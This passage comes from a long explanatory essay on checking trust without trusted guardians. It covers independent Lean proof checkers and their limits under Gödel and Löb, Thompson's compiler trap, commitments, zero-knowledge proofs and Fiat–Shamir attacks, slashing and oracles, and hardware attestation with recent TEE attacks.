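Even for honest mistakes, multiplying the rates is valid only if the errors are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they are in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. They gave the same specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student, working alone, wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all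 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many cases as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same parts. Most failures still involved only one program, so comparing programs would have caught many errors, though far fewer than if the failures had been independent.

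Lean's checkers may also share mistakes because developers who copy the official kernel's behaviour can copy its errors too. In a January discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Breitner remarked that people writing a checker had little to use as a specification except that kernel. Lean4Lean handles the relevant type definitions with code adapted from the official kernel, and it had the July bug too.

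In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) saw the July episode as evidence against the whole practice of storing proofs so that others can recheck them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. He also argued that systems that store full proofs tend to put too much into their kernels, which makes them harder to get right.

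Selsam's results, which de Moura reported two days later, weaken the first objection because nanoda rejected every exploit in that batch. It did accept a bogus proof later in August, however. The second objection is harder to dismiss. Breitner thinks the theory behind the type definitions involved in the July bug is sound, but describes their implementation as full of awkward bookkeeping. The developers are now simplifying that part of the logic.

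### More checkers, and checkers that come with proofs

Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test bench for proof checkers, now runs 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Several of the checkers are variants of the same program, and a few, such as those in COBOL and TeX, are closer to curiosities. Nine of the 36 accept at least one invalid proof. Nanoda, Lean4Lean and the official kernel reject all 97, but the developers add known exploits to the tests, so a perfect score mainly shows that a checker has none of the flaws people have already found.

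Breitner thought the real fix was a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. Breitner first tried something more modest, having Claude modify nanoda so that it justified each of its own steps in a simpler logical system. This would have certified each verdict without proving anything about the checker in general. The modified checker could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

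The next attempt produced con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche and a companion, con-ron, and reports on the progress of Lean4Lean, though "verified" covers something different in each case.

| Checker | What its proof covers | What a user still relies on |
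|---|---|---|
| con-leche | Every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory | Consistency of that set theory, the checking of con-leche's own proof, and Lean's compiler, runtime and arithmetic library |
| con-ron | A Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm | The assumptions behind con-leche's proof, the tool that links the Rust code to Lean, and Rust's compiler and runtime |
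| Lean4Lean | When finished, that the program implements a formal account of Lean's logic and that this logic is consistent | The verification was still incomplete in October |

A *model* here is an interpretation that turns every type into a set and every proof into a member of one. `False` becomes the empty set. If everything con-leche accepts fits the model, it can't accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set. con-leche may still refuse a correct proof, which is inconvenient but doesn't let a falsehood through. In the Arena, it declines six of the 150 valid proofs.

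con-ron addresses faults below the algorithm. If con-leche's proof is right, any remaining soundness bug is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and de Moura thinks Rust's are very unlikely to contain the same one. A user who runs both therefore gains something from diversity even though the two checkers share their logic.

Lean4Lean is the oldest of these projects. Carneiro (2024) presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It could check all of Mathlib, running 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel, and because it was written in Lean, people could use Lean to prove things about it. The July bug involved inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. The consistency proof did not yet cover these types when the bug came to light. De Moura thinks anyone trying to finish the proof would have run into the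 bug. By December, Breitner had heard that an AI had completed the underlying theory, but nobody had published the result.

In November, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community used con-leche in its rush to check it.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof about its replacement. However, the Arena uses con-leche's own development as one of its tests, and nanoda, Lean4Lean and many other checkers also accept it. A false proof of soundness would have had to get past all of them. A sceptic can still worry that the checkers share a bug, but that worry is much narrower than the original one about every proof an AI might submit.

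### What Gödel and Löb rule out

A checker verified in its own logic is limited in what it can establish, even if all its code is correct. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory *T* whose axioms a program can list and that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Such a theory can express its own consistency as Con(*T*), the statement that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in *T*. Gödel showed that if *T* is consistent, *T* does not prove Con(*T*).

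Martin Löb later proved a more general result. The notation □P stands for the arithmetical statement that *T* proves P. By *Löb's theorem*, if *T* proves □P → P, then *T* proves P. The formula □P → P means that if *T* has a proof of P, then P is true. *T* can prove this seemingly harmless formula only when it can also prove P itself.

Gödel's result follows from Löb's theorem by taking P to be a contradiction, ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write Con(*T*). If *T* proved Con(*T*), it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

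Suppose a checker can accept every theorem of Lean's logic, *T*. If *T* is consistent, Lean cannot prove without extra assumptions that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`, because that would amount to proving Con(*T*). Lean also cannot prove the stronger claim that everything the checker accepts is true. That claim includes □P → P (if P is provable, then P) for every P, and by Löb's theorem a consistent *T* cannot prove all of these.

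con-leche's proof avoids this by assuming that a certain set theory is consistent. This isn't much of an extra demand. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist, if it is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino add that the two systems prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who believes Lean's logic is consistent has therefore already accepted an assumption of the same strength.

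The theorems still allow plenty of useful verification. Lean can prove that a particular program accepts a file only if the file contains a derivation that Lean's rules allow. This claim doesn't require the rules to be consistent. De Moura calls the July fault an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, so attempting such a proof would have exposed it.

A proof in *T* of *T*'s own consistency wouldn't help anyone who doubted *T*, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that *T* is consistent, but then the stronger theory's consistency can be doubted too. Proof can't end this second regress. Mathematicians stop it by accepting some axioms, partly because long use of them has produced no contradiction. Unlike human guardians, axioms can't be bribed, though mathematicians may be wrong to accept them.

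### The compiler underneath

A proof about con-leche's source code protects people only if the program that runs does what the source code describes. A compiler translates the source code into that program, and Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described how a compiler could add malicious code to a program without leaving any trace in source code.

Thompson's attack starts with a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it, and restores the original source. From then on, clean source code produces a corrupt compiler, which produces a corrupt login program, and reading the source will not reveal why. The same method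 could make a proof checker accept one chosen false theorem.

David A. Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler to check the first:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler whose machine code may look quite different from the suspect's, but which should behave as the source specifies.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
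3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the last two files should match exactly, because they come from the same source and from compilers that behave identically. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap and the unrelated compiler does not, the files will differ. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler, and used it to expose a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

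The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler may be slow or have bugs, as long as it compiles this one program correctly and does not contain a matching trap. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody must still check the source for back doors.

Diversity works better here than it did against the Collatz file because the attacker has to act first. Someone who corrupts a compiler does not know which second compiler a user will choose years later. Kumar's file, by contrast, got past two checkers that anyone could study beforehand. People who receive proofs from strangers could recover some of Wheeler's advantage by choosing an extra checker after the proof arrives.

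Another reply is to verify the machine code itself. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete program running as a Linux process on an x86 processor, the kind in most personal computers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Such a proof doesn't depend on a correct compiler, but it does depend on an accurate formal description of the processor's instructions, which Leip says is notably harder to write for x86 than for some other designs. Thompson had also pointed out that an attacker could hide the same kind of trap at a lower level, even in the hardware.

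### A regress that shrinks unevenly

Adding human guards does not make the question easier. The supervisor who shared the warehouse worker's bribe was no more reliable than the guard, and a third guard would raise the same doubt. A chain of checkers, by contrast, can replace a large question with a smaller one at each step. Whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is right becomes a question about a checker, and con-leche's proof then reduces that question to one about a set theory, some other checkers, and the software and hardware they run on.

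Repairs to a checker also accumulate. Anyone can run an old proof through the corrected version, and after the July fix the Collatz file no longer passed for anyone who had installed the update. With human guards, a replacement may accept the same bribe, and nobody can rerun last year's inspections with a more honest inspector.

The improvement is smallest at the bottom of the chain. The overflowing counter, the arithmetic library and the faulty text function were all in ordinary software that no proof about the kernel's rules covered. Lean now offers a build of the official kernel in which memory corruption stops the program instead of silently changing its answer, but this defends against only one class of fault. Size is also a problem. De Moura mentions one theorem whose Lean files exceed 50 million lines, and writes that the current method of running external checkers does not scale to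 that size. If only a few organisations can recheck such proofs, everyone else will have to trust their reports.

People therefore remain in the chain, mostly as maintainers. They have to install fixes, add new exploits to the tests and supervise the AI that proves the next checker sound. A dishonest maintainer could still do harm, for instance by shipping an altered checker. But Lean's code and tests are public, so an outsider can repeat the work without the maintainer's permission. People who rely on a proof are protected only if some outsider does this.

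## What cryptographic commitments and proofs can bind an agent to

A proof checker can tell whether a program obeys a policy, but many rules concern what people do to one another. For example, a bidder might change a bid after seeing the others, or a company might run different software from what its customers paid for. The usual remedy is a third party, such as an auctioneer or an auditor, who then needs a guardian too. In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) imagined the ideal third party as a deity on everybody's side, who would receive all the inputs, return the right result and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers try to provide this service with mathematics.

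In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), Szabo argues that a designer who assumes an honest third party leaves a security hole that somebody else must fix. Szabo had helped to build one such party, a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites. The leading authority charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security software itself cost a few dollars. Szabo favours replacing "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which makes the hole easier to see. Mathematics can sometimes replace an institution entirely, but more often it lets a simpler third party replace a complex one. Szabo concedes that "all security protocols have security holes", because every protocol depends on somebody.

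### Sealing a message

A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. Its author publishes a value *c* that fixes a message *m* without showing it, and later opens the commitment by revealing *m* and any other inputs used to compute *c*. The commitment is *hiding* if *c* gives others no usable information about *m*, and *binding* if the author cannot open *c* as two different messages.

The simplest kind uses a hash function *H*, which turns data of any length into a short, random-looking string. The author picks a long random number *r*, puts it in front of the message, and publishes

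*c* = *H*(*r*‖*m*)

where ‖ joins the two strings. To open the commitment, the author reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash. The commitment is binding as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The random number does the hiding. Without it, a rival who knew that the message was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which one matched.

A cryptographic commitment binds an agent only to a message. A bidder who regrets a sealed bid can refuse to open it. A forecaster can commit to ten different predictions and open only the one that came true, so the audience has to know how many commitments the forecaster made.

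The *Pedersen commitment* uses powers instead of a hash:

*c* = *g*ᵐ · *h*ʳ

Everyone knows *g* and *h*, and all the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Take the prime 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 8. The powers of 2 run through eleven different remainders and then repeat, so exponents count modulo 11. To commit to the message 4 with *r* = 5, the author computes 2⁴ × 8⁵. Both factors leave the remainder 16, and 16 × 16 = 256 leaves the remainder 3, so the author publishes *c* = 3.

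These are all the ways to open that commitment:

| Message *m* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching *r* | 10 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Every message has exactly one matching *r*, so someone who sees only the 3 learns nothing about the message, even with unlimited computing power. But perfect hiding rules out perfect binding, because the same commitment can be opened to other messages. It binds its author only if the author cannot find those other openings.

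Here the author can, because 8 = 2³. The commitment is 2 raised to the power *m* + 3*r*, so any pair (*m*, *r*) with the same total will open it. The original pair gives 4 + 3 × 5 = 19, and so does 7 + 3 × 4. Anyone who knows that *h* = *g*³ can commit to 4 and later open the commitment as 7, with *r* = 4.

Anyone can spot the exponent 3 in a system this small. Real systems use around 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and cryptographers believe that no ordinary computer could work out the exponent from *g* and *h*. But a person who made *h* by choosing the exponent first would know it, and nobody could tell by looking at *h*. Binding therefore depends on who generated *h* and whether they kept the exponent. The commitment was supposed to remove a guardian, but the person who generated *h* becomes a new one and could cheat without being detected.

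### Getting rid of the secret

Cryptographers call this kind of preparation a *trusted setup*. It produces public values along with a secret that would let its holder cheat. One way to make it safer is for several people to build the public value together in a ceremony. Suppose the first participant secretly picks 7 and publishes 2⁷, which leaves 13. The second secretly picks 2 and squares the 13, which leaves 8. The exponent of *h* is now 7 × 2 = 14, or 3 modulo 11, but with numbers of realistic size neither participant could find it alone.

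More people can join in the same way. A cheat would then need every participant's number, so one honest participant who deletes theirs protects everybody. Each participant must also prove that they built on the previous value, because otherwise the last one could discard it and publish a power of 2 whose exponent they know.

Szabo describes a similar arrangement in which a chain of *N* relays hides who sent a message as long as one relay is trustworthy. This improves on the warehouse, where a corrupt supervisor took a share of the bribe. In a ceremony, extra participants can't undo the protection that an honest one provides, and a sceptic can take part and be the honest one. But the participants may all run the same software, and a fault in it could expose all their numbers at once.

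Some setups need no secret. A designer can hash a public phrase and derive *h* from the hash, so that nobody, including the designer, starts out knowing the exponent. Proof systems that rely only on hash functions can also work without a secret, though their proofs tend to be longer.

### Proving a computation without showing it

A commitment doesn't show that the hidden message obeys any rule. For that, the author can add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Suppose the person who made *h* = 8 wants to prove that they know its exponent without giving away the 3:

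1. The prover picks a random number, say 6, and sends 2⁶, which leaves 18.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The prover sends 6 + 4 × 3 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁷ equals 18 × 8⁴. Both leave 13, so the verifier accepts.

The random 6 masks the 3 in the reply. A prover who doesn't know the exponent can prepare for only one challenge out of eleven, and with realistically large numbers the chance of guessing right is negligible. The proof is convincing only because the challenge comes after the opening number. A prover who knew the challenge in advance could cheat every time by choosing the reply first and then working out an opening number to fit.

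Similar methods can cover a whole program. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a secret input for which an agreed program gives a certain output. This does not establish that the input is truthful or the program sensible. *VRMaaS* (2026), for example, describes a way for a company to prove that its scores came from the reward model it had committed to. A reward model scores another AI's answers during training, and the proof would be equally valid if the model rewarded bad answers.

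A *succinct* proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than running the program again. It relies on spot checks, which Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares to a professor grading 10 of 100 homework answers, chosen at random after the student has handed in all of them. If half the answers are wrong, the professor has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of missing every error, but a single wrong answer goes unnoticed nine times in ten. Proof systems solve this by rewriting the computation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, so one error changes almost every value, and a check at a random point nearly always exposes it.

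*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that GKR, a protocol that checks a computation layer by layer, accepts a false claim. For fifty layers with about a million values each, that chance is less than one in 10³³. But Kim points out that the checks must also express the intended rule exactly. If one is missing, the protocol will reliably prove a weaker statement than its designers intended.

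This happened in Zcash, a cryptocurrency whose Orchard system uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), the rules that each payment's proof had to satisfy lacked one constraint, so a dishonest prover could bypass the check that ties a transaction to the correct key. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby write in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard undetected. Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (The Block, *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*), and developers fixed it within days. Because the payments are private, no cryptographic test can show whether anyone exploited the flaw.

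Software can search for missing constraints, but it needs checking too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a fault in a program that several such tools rely on. The program reported that 2*a* + *b* = 4 has no solution, although *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 is one. It had treated *a* and *b* as bits without checking that anything limited them to 0 or 1. A tool that used this program could have passed a flawed set of rules as safe. The developers fixed the fault in February 2026 by moving six lines of code.

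### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

The four-step proof above convinces only the verifier who chose the challenge, because anyone else has to consider that the prover may have bribed the verifier to choose an easy one. The *Fiat–Shamir method*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986, doesn't need a verifier to choose the challenge. Instead, the prover hashes the statement and everything sent so far, and uses the result as the challenge. If the prover changes the opening number, the challenge changes too. Anyone can later repeat the hash and check the proof, which removes one more agent from the chain.

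David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that this is secure in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a source of pure randomness. In that model, a cheater can only keep trying. *VRMaaS* bounds the advantage from *Q* attempts by *Q*/2^κ, where κ is the length of the hash in bits. With 2⁵⁰ attempts and a 256-bit hash, the advantage is at most 2⁻²⁰⁶.

Real hash functions, however, are short public programs, and other programs can contain them. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to prove false statements in a proof system that companies sell. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the idea in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* with an imaginary system in which a prover can lie about a program's output whenever the challenge equals the true output. A live verifier would almost never pick such a challenge. Under Fiat–Shamir,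 though, the prover can write a program that computes the challenge and outputs it, so the two are always equal. The prover can then "prove" the false statement that the program printed "BANANAS".

The real attack works on versions of GKR in which the prover commits to a secret input. The malicious program receives its own hash as part of that input, computes which places the challenges will test, and arranges its calculation so that those places pass. Changing to a different hash function doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker can also hide the trick inside a useful program. In Quanta Magazine's example, a doctored grading program gives every student the same grade as the original, so testing its grades wouldn't reveal the change, but it lets a student prove that wrong answers received full marks.

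The attacker still has to get users to accept the doctored program, and that program must be able to compute the hash. Simple proofs like the one about the exponent 3 are not at risk, because they contain no program for an attacker to write. Polyhedra, which offered a version of the system under attack, quickly released a patch.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting in theory but does not expect practical attacks. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that, for now, he worried more about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir software. Ran Canetti of Boston University thinks the attack is probably serious, because programmers often modify complex code and an attacker could slip something in. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University believes someone could use it to steal money.

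*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, when a program generates the statement the prover must prove. The main condition remains that the attacker must control that program's code. Fenzi also proves that security can be restored fairly simply, by computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program.

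Another possible defence is to allow only programs too simple to compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider this impractical because designers make hash functions simple and proof systems powerful. They propose making the prover solve a puzzle before computing each challenge. The puzzle takes more work than the program can do, so the program cannot predict its own challenge, but the verifier can check the solution quickly. Their security proof covers three-message protocols and relies on its own idealised model, and they warn that an attack outside the model remains possible.

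*Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) shows that for one classic design no attack can work against every choice of components, although some choices make the design unsound whichever hash function it uses. *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) proves the security of several systems, including the popular Plonk, though again in the random oracle model.

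Thaler's concern about ordinary bugs is well founded. If a programmer leaves a value out of the hash, a prover can choose that value after seeing the challenge. Ciobotaru et al. describe a new attack on implementations with this flaw, which they attribute to causes ranging from misunderstanding to attempts to speed up the software. For anyone relying on these proofs today, such mistakes and missing constraints like the one in Zcash look like the more immediate danger, because an attacker can exploit them without persuading anyone to adopt a new program.

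### Deposits that software can take

Cryptography cannot prevent every broken promise, so some rules need a penalty. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo calls enforcement after a breach *reactive* security, and thinks good contract design can reduce but not eliminate the need for it. *Slashing* automates part of this enforcement. An agent places a deposit under the control of a program, which takes the deposit if anyone submits proof of a violation.

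Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *D* the deposit, and *p* the probability that someone proves the violation. A cheat who keeps the gain can expect to make *g* − *pD*. Slashing therefore deters a person who cares only about money when

*pD* > *g*

Suppose cheating brings in 100, as it did for the warehouse worker, and the deposit is 300. If the chance of proof is one half, the expected loss is 150 and cheating doesn't pay. If the chance is one quarter, the expected loss is 75, and the deposit would have to exceed 400 to deter cheating. If nobody can prove the violation, as with counterfeit coins in Orchard, no deposit is large enough.

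Slashing works best when the violation produces the proof. Validators on Ethereum and some other blockchains, which are shared records of transactions, put up deposits and vote on which block of transactions to add next. A validator who votes for two rival blocks at the same point might help somebody spend the same money twice. Each vote carries a digital signature that can only be made with the validator's secret key, so the two votes together are complete evidence. The program only has to check that the signatures are valid and the votes conflict.

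Bribery is also much harder here than in the warehouse. Anyone who has both votes can submit them, often for a reward, so the validator would have to pay off everyone who might have seen them. Proof is almost certain as long as the two votes reach the same honest observer while the deposit is still locked, so validators have to wait before they can withdraw it.

Premise 4, that a verdict can take effect without an agent to carry it out, is most convincing here, because the program already controls the deposit. It is less convincing if a blockchain's users can agree to undo what a program has done, as Ethereum's users did after the DAO theft in 2016.

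The program also can't distinguish fraud from accident. An operator who runs the same key on a main computer and a backup may sign two conflicting votes by mistake and lose the deposit. A thief who steals the key risks only the owner's money. *g* may also be larger than it looks, because a validator could bet that the currency will fall and then attack it.

Failures to act are harder to judge because they leave no contradictory signed messages. The program can record that a validator's vote is missing and charge a small penalty, but it cannot determine whether the validator was lazy, had lost power, or had sent a vote that others blocked.

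### Facts from outside the system

A program can examine signatures, hashes and proofs directly. But if an insurance contract pays a farmer when less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June, the program cannot measure the rain, so someone must report it. Blockchain developers call such a source an *oracle*, which is unrelated to the random oracle above. The *oracle problem* is that cryptography can show who reported a fact and that nobody altered the report, but not that the report is true. If a clerk types 12 instead of 21, the signature is still valid, a zero-knowledge proof can still show that the program calculated the payment correctly, and the farmer receives money that was not due. The AI model that supplied hotel ratings to the Airlock was an oracle in this sense.

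A common remedy is to ask several reporters and take the middle answer. With seven reporters, up to three liars cannot push the result outside the range of the honest answers, but four can. The reporters can also put up deposits, which they lose if their answers are too far from the middle one. This discourages a lone liar, but it rewards agreement rather than truth. Suppose someone who stands to gain 1,000,000 from a false report pays four of the seven reporters 100,000 each. The four agree with one another, so they keep their deposits, and the three who told the truth lose theirs. In the deterrence condition, *p* is then zero for the liars.

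The contract could instead use a rain gauge that signs its own readings, with a chip that attests to the software it is running. This removes the clerk and the seven reporters, but the farmer can still lower the readings by covering the gauge.

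## Hardware roots of trust and the maker behind them

A rain gauge's signed readings are only as reliable as the program that produced them, and the signature alone does not show which program that was. Likewise, a proof about a program does not show that a particular computer is running it. Even if a payment program has been proved never to exceed its spending limit, a customer who sends a request to a distant server cannot tell whether the answer came from that program, an older version with a known fault, or an imitation. Asking the software to identify itself does not help, because an imitation can send the right name.

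Engineers try to close the gap with a component that ordinary software cannot rewrite, called a *hardware root of trust*. It holds a secret key and starts the record of what the machine loads. Every later check relies on this component.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the hardware loads the firmware, the firmware loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the operating system. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the result goes into a protected register by the rule

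new = *H*(old ‖ *H*(component))

The whole sequence has four steps:

1. Switching the machine on sets the register to zero.
2. The fixed program hashes the firmware, updates the register and starts the firmware.
3. The firmware hashes the boot loader, updates the register and starts the boot loader.
4. The boot loader hashes the operating system, updates the register and starts the operating system.

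Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. A malicious boot loader therefore cannot erase the record that the firmware made of it before running it.

As a toy example, suppose the firmware hashes to 41, the boot loader to 17 and the operating system to 52, and the outer *H* takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 41 gives 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. Joining 41 and 17 gives 4117, which leaves 43. Joining 43 and 52 gives 4352, which leaves 84.

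| What the machine loads | After firmware | After boot loader | After operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved components | 41 | 43 | 84 |
| Altered firmware (hash 42) | 42 | 46 | 93 |
| Altered boot loader (hash 18) | 41 | 44 | 87 |
| Altered operating system (hash 53) | 41 | 43 | 85 |

Changing any stage alters the final value, and so does changing the order. Measuring the boot loader before the firmware would give 37. But the toy hash is easy to cheat. Someone with the altered boot loader could choose an operating system whose hash is 49, and 4449 again leaves a remainder of 84. Nobody knows how to find such a match with a real hash function.

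The register records only what the machine loaded. If an attacker later takes over the running operating system through a bug, the value is still 84. Nothing measures the fixed program that runs first, either. If that program records a false hash for the firmware, the rest of the record is worthless, so the user has to trust whoever built the program into the chip.

Measured boot also doesn't stop anything from running. Many devices use *secure boot* to block firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that someone with physical access to a device can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing the power supply during the signature check. Defences exist, such as repeating the check, but not every device includes them.

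### Who vouches for the answer

*Attestation* gives a remote verifier evidence of the register's value. The verifier sends a random number so that an old answer cannot be reused. The chip signs that number together with the register value, using a device key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The verifier then checks the manufacturer's certificate, which ties the key to a genuine chip, and compares the register value with a list of acceptable values. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key or version.

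| Link | What has to be true | Party relied on |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement | The fixed program hashes the firmware honestly | The chip's designer and factory |
| Device key | Nobody has copied it | The factory, and whoever has had physical access to the chip since |
| Certificate | The manufacturer certifies only keys inside genuine chips | The manufacturer, including its custody of the signing key |
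| Acceptable values | Each value on the list belongs to software that deserves to be there | The software's publisher and whoever compiles the list |
| Revocation | Somebody discovers a stolen key and announces it, and the verifier looks | The manufacturer, the finder and the verifier |

A chip company now fills the role of Szabo's certificate authority. Outsiders can check only some of these links. If the source code is public and the compiler always gives the same output, anyone can build the software and work out the value that belongs on the list. A proof about a program such as con-leche could then apply to a remote machine. But every update changes the value, so somebody has to keep adding new entries and removing versions with known security holes. Revoking stolen keys is even less reliable, because a key can be copied without its owner noticing.

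A truthful attestation can show which software is running on a server without showing that the client is connected to that server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the client checks a legitimate server and then encrypts its data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

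### A sealed room inside somebody else's computer

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel sells SGX for parts of applications and TDX for whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers Confidential Computing for its AI chips.

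Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the appeal of secure enclaves as a separation of roles in which a cloud company runs the chip, a processor company secures it, and the customer controls the data. The cloud company shouldn't be able to see what the customer is computing, and the customer gets a signed attestation that the right code ran. Intel (2026) cautiously promises that its technology "helps ensure" that data stay isolated and encrypted even in memory.

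In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company called van Schaik tested this protection against a physical attack. In *TEE.fail*, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from systems using SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, mostly because they bought it second-hand. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, and a server's operator already has both.

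One of the keys was the kind that Intel's attestation depends on. With it, the group could sign reports for unprotected software and also pass Nvidia's attestation. The machines the keys came from still had the status "UpToDate", the best available. A verifier who checked the signature, the certificate, the list of values and the revocations would have found nothing wrong.

Intel responded to *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) by saying that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and according to SC Media neither company intended to issue mitigations. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The makers had stated their limits in advance, so accusing them of breaking a promise would be unfair. But *TEE.fail* found that customers were relying on more than the makers offered.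 The security of server TEEs depends on the data centre's operator keeping intruders away from the hardware, yet several blockchain services use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. One of these, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month, and a dishonest operator could have extracted its secrets and profited undetected.

A software update will not fix this. Intel's older design for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. To cover a terabyte on servers, the designers gave up some of the protection. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in processors already sold. Some blockchain services have instead begun to check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only listed processors in secure places. Both measures are sensible, but they require users to trust the operator again, which the hardware was supposed to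 make unnecessary.

The attacks got worse in 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a small circuit board with $159 worth of parts to make a server's memory miss updates, so the processor kept reading old data as if it were new. They compare the encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. On TDX, they could start a virtual machine containing a back door and obtain a valid attestation report that described a legitimate one. Earlier attacks on up-to-date TDX systems could only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Attackers don't always need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes forging attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone.

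Redesign has been slow by comparison. Intel announced in October that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX, though Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* attributes this to changing customer needs rather than to the attacks. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building physical protection into the back of the silicon, apparently for its Versal reconfigurable chips and not for the server processors that the researchers attacked.

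### When the owner is the attacker

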